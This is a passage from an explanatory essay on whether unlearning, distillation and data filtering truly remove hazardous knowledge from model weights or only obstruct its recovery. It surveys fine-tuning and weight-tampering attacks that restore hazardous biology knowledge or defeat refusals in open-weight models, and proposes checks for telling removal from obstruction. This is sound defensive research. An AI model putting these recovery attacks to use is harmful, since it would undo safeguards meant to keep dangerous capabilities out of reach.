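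After unlearning, several published methods matched that figure of roughly 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, including one that works on the outputs and another that works on the activations. The retrained network got the same fine-tuning and stayed at about 50%. This is very direct evidence that the knowledge was still present after unlearning, because the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers and the control shows that they couldn't be worked out from it.

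Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that would predict which methods resist. One is distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ. The other is whether a barrier separates the two networks. To find out, they blended the weights,

θ(m) = (1 − m)·θ₀ + m·θᵤ,

and measured accuracy as m went from 0 to 1. If accuracy on the retained data stays high all the way, unlearning has moved the network only a short way within the same region of good solutions, and further training can easily carry it back. If accuracy collapses in between, there is a barrier. Between the original network and the retrained one there was a clear barrier. The methods that were easy to undo had none, and they had also moved the weights the least.

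They turned these observations into three new methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retained data.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning creates a barrier by making the network halfway between the old and new weights perform badly.

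The two methods that increase distance resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. The method that builds a barrier was less resistant and had moved the weights comparatively little, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider distance the more reliable predictor of resistance. Adding TAR as an extra stage after unlearning did not increase resistance in this setting. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

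A large distance doesn't in general mean that the knowledge is gone, as the earlier example of doubling some weights and halving others showed. Noise is more likely to remove information, but only if there is enough of it. The silent neuron from an earlier section stores the 1,000 birth years in its outgoing weights as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Weight Distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Anyone who rounded the noisy weights to the nearest of the four values would still get about 99% of the years right, and if the neuron stays silent, training on the retained data won't alter those weights. Five times as much noise would lower the figure to about 54%, but the rest of the model would also get five times as much noise.

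*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) goes further in this direction by repeatedly blending the weights with freshly initialised ones. If 1% of each weight came from random numbers in every round, 100 rounds would leave 37% of the original value and 500 rounds less than 1%. Training on the retained data between rounds can rebuild general skills but can't restore anyone's birth year, because nothing in that data depends on it. Enough rounds would therefore remove the knowledge. However, the method's stated goal is to delay relearning, and it is partly meant to do so by raising the condition number of the weights, which measures how unevenly they stretch different inputs. A high condition number can slow training whether or not the weights still hold the knowledge, so a tester can't infer from a longer delay how much of it comes from removal.

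### Fresh weights

Distilling an unlearned model into a new one goes further by discarding the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate the outputs of one that had never seen it. This should be an ideal form of unlearning, but a few steps of further fine-tuning reversed it. When they instead trained a student from random weights to imitate an unlearned model, the student acquired the desired behaviour without the unwanted capabilities.

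The data-processing inequality explains the difference. When the student is new, everything it learns about the forget set has to pass through the teacher's outputs:

forget set → teacher's weights → teacher's outputs on the training texts → student's weights.

Provided the texts themselves don't give the answers away, it follows that

I(Y; student's weights) ≤ I(Y; teacher's outputs on those texts).

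Distillation can't pass on a list stored in a silent neuron, because the list never affects an output. But a student that starts from the taught weights already contains the list, and it can keep the list unchanged while learning to match the never-taught model's outputs.

How much the student learns about the birth years depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. The student learns nothing about them if the teacher gives all four years equal probability. But if the teacher always avoids the right year, a student that sees those outputs can learn to avoid it too, which by the accuracy formula amounts to up to 415 bits over the whole list.

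Training a large student from random weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, which distils the unlearned model into a partly noised copy of itself. They report that it also makes unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. The inequality no longer gives a guarantee, since some of the old information may survive the noise. Adding more noise removes more of that information, but distillation then has more to rebuild. In the small logic networks of Kodama and colleagues, distilled students hardly ever recovered a missing clause from training on the others, which fits the same account.

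### Never teaching the knowledge

The remaining route is to keep the knowledge out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the original training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If the filter is perfect, the result is by definition a never-taught model, and no procedure can recover a birth year that never entered its weights.

When a filtered model answers correctly after a fine-tuning attack, the attacker has taught it the answers, or enough to guess them. The number of steps it withstands therefore measures how much training it takes to teach the subject. That depends on how much text the attacker has and how hard the subject is, and it can be small. A model that was never taught a list of 1,000 birth years could learn them in minutes from someone who has the list, and could use them without any training if a user pasted the list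 into the prompt. Filtering protects only where the attacker doesn't already have the information in a usable form.

With filtering, the main evidence that knowledge is absent is the record of what went into training, whereas the other routes rely on tests of the finished model. That evidence therefore depends on how much the filter catches. If each person's birth year appears in 1,000 sentences and the filter catches 99% of them, ten sentences per person get through, and the model may learn some of the years. A filter that looks for the words "born in" would also miss a sentence saying that Tova Lindqvist turned 21 in 1983. Real subjects such as biology are even harder to filter, because much of the hazardous knowledge follows from knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

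Developers could measure such leaks by planting invented facts in the documents that the filter is supposed to catch. After training, they would test for those facts as described for the birth years. Any facts they recover must have slipped through the filter. This would show how well the filter catches whole documents, but not how much a model can infer from what remains.

An existing model would have to be retrained on filtered data, which Deeb and Roger call impractical because the datasets are so large. This objection is weaker for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway.

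### What outside tests have found

Most figures for tamper resistance come from the developers of the method being tested, and outside researchers tend to find less resistance. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of each and released all 64 models. They attacked the models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology for selected methods, using the best version of each. The last column is a conversation score with a maximum of 1.

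| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

RepNoise and representation rerouting, which pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original directions, look almost perfect when tested only with prompts. Tampering brings back most of the knowledge they hid. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Their strongest attacks trained on biology papers, so the attacks may have taught the models a little, but a model can learn very little in 16 steps.

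TAR is the exception in the table, and its conversation score suggests that the model is generally impaired. Che and colleagues report that the TAR models often struggled with basic fluency, so they may fail biology questions after an attack because they perform poorly at everything. The 36% is also the best result from only six tampering attacks, whereas one of the 26 attacks in the TAR paper reached 68%. The two studies used different versions of the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate how much a worst-case result depends on the number and variety of attacks tried.

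Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to measure such damage with a single number. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied safety (one minus accuracy on hazardous biology) by capability (average accuracy on three general tests). A model's tamper resistance is the average of this product over the whole attack. The TAR model came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144.

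A safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its capability was also below chance. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer at all, in which case its high safety score is almost no evidence about whether it still knew any biology. A model that had lost the knowledge but could still guess would have a safety of only 0.75. The metric is useful for finding defences that wreck a model, but a higher score isn't evidence of more complete removal.

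Phi-3 Mini, which has no special defence, ranked first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected synthetic training data may have had an effect similar to filtering. This is only a conjecture, and each test has just 100 questions, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

The broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests refusal rather than missing knowledge. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. For every model, including five with added defences such as TAR, at least one attack raised the score for helping with harmful requests above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that refuses still has the relevant knowledge, so these results don't show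 whether unlearning or filtering can remove it, but they do show that defences can fail when attackers tune their settings. *TamperBench* also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which says that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### Removal or high cost

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should count against a defence. Rosati and colleagues consider a defence viable if an attack takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume an attacker with limited computing power, because anyone with a large share of the computing power used for the original training could train an unprotected model instead. On this view, it does not matter whether the knowledge is still in the weights, as long as extracting it is no easier than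 getting it elsewhere.

Even after knowledge is completely removed, anyone can teach it to the model again, so removal can only raise the effort of recovery to the effort of teaching. Obstruction can in principle make recovery just as hard. Making it even harder would bring little benefit, because an attacker could teach an undefended model instead.

Those who want the knowledge removed from the weights object that nobody knows how much effort recovery takes. Developers can measure only the easiest attack found so far, and an untried one may be far easier. TAR's history supports this objection, since the number of fine-tuning steps it was claimed to resist fell from thousands to hundreds within about a year. If the knowledge is absent from the weights, even a better attack can't recover it. Deeb and Roger prefer to test for removal, and they ask developers to state whether a method is meant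 to remove knowledge or to obstruct its recovery.

Two features of open weights strengthen the case for removing knowledge rather than obstructing its recovery. The developer can't withdraw the weights, so a defence has to hold against every procedure invented later. And once one person recovers the knowledge, they can publish the altered weights or a small adapter. An obstruction that would stop nearly all individual attackers may therefore protect very little if one capable group is willing to share its work.

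The view that it is enough to make recovery difficult is more convincing for a model behind a developer's own servers, where customers can fine-tune only under supervision and the developer can change the defence after an attack. For published weights, anyone claiming that recovery is difficult should at least report how many different procedures the claim covers and what the best of them achieved.

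### Telling obstruction from absence

Several tests together can help determine whether a defended model lacks the knowledge or only resists its recovery, but no single test is conclusive. The table lists the expected results for the birth years.

| Check | List absent | List present, recovery obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Many different procedures, scored on held-out people | All close to 25% | Above 25% if any of them avoids the obstruction |
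| Fine-tuning on the list itself | About as fast as a never-taught model | Often much slower |
| Fine-tuning on new invented people | About as fast as a never-taught model | Slower, if the obstruction covers the whole topic |
| Bits added to bring out the answers | About as many as the answers contain | Far fewer, once something removes the obstruction |

The procedures need to differ in kind, because if the obstruction was built against one type of fine-tuning, trying that type at forty learning rates will fail. It is better to combine full fine-tuning with rounding, pruning, changes to the activations, training on unrelated text, and methods that train few parameters. Testers should report the best result on held-out people next to the best result of the same search on a model that was never taught the facts.

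Fine-tuning a defended model on facts about new people would take little compute, but published evaluations of these defences don't seem to include this check. The RepNoise paper tested whether its model could still learn, but on tasks far from the forbidden subject. If a defended model learns the birth years of 1,000 new people at the normal speed and still can't produce those of the original people, the defence probably doesn't obstruct learning such facts in general, though it could still obstruct learning them for the original names. For hazardous subjects, testers could use harmless facts from the same field.

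Counting bits can prove that knowledge is present when an adapter too small to hold the answers brings them out. Absence is harder to prove, because if no small adapter works, the list may be gone or nobody may have found the right adapter. Excess description length has the same limitation, because it is zero both for a model that has lost the list and for one that still has it but that an obstruction keeps at 2 bits per person.

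Nobody can read a list of birth years directly from a large model's weights. But the developer has the weights from before and after the defence and can check which ones changed. Any layer that the training left untouched still contains everything it did before. RMU leaves the upper layers unchanged, so if those layers held part of the knowledge, RMU did not remove it completely. To find out whether they did, the developer could put the original lower layers back under the defended model's upper ones and see whether the answers return. As with copied activations, this check is most informative when few layers need restoring. Changed weights are harder to judge, because the change may have either hidden a fact or erased it.
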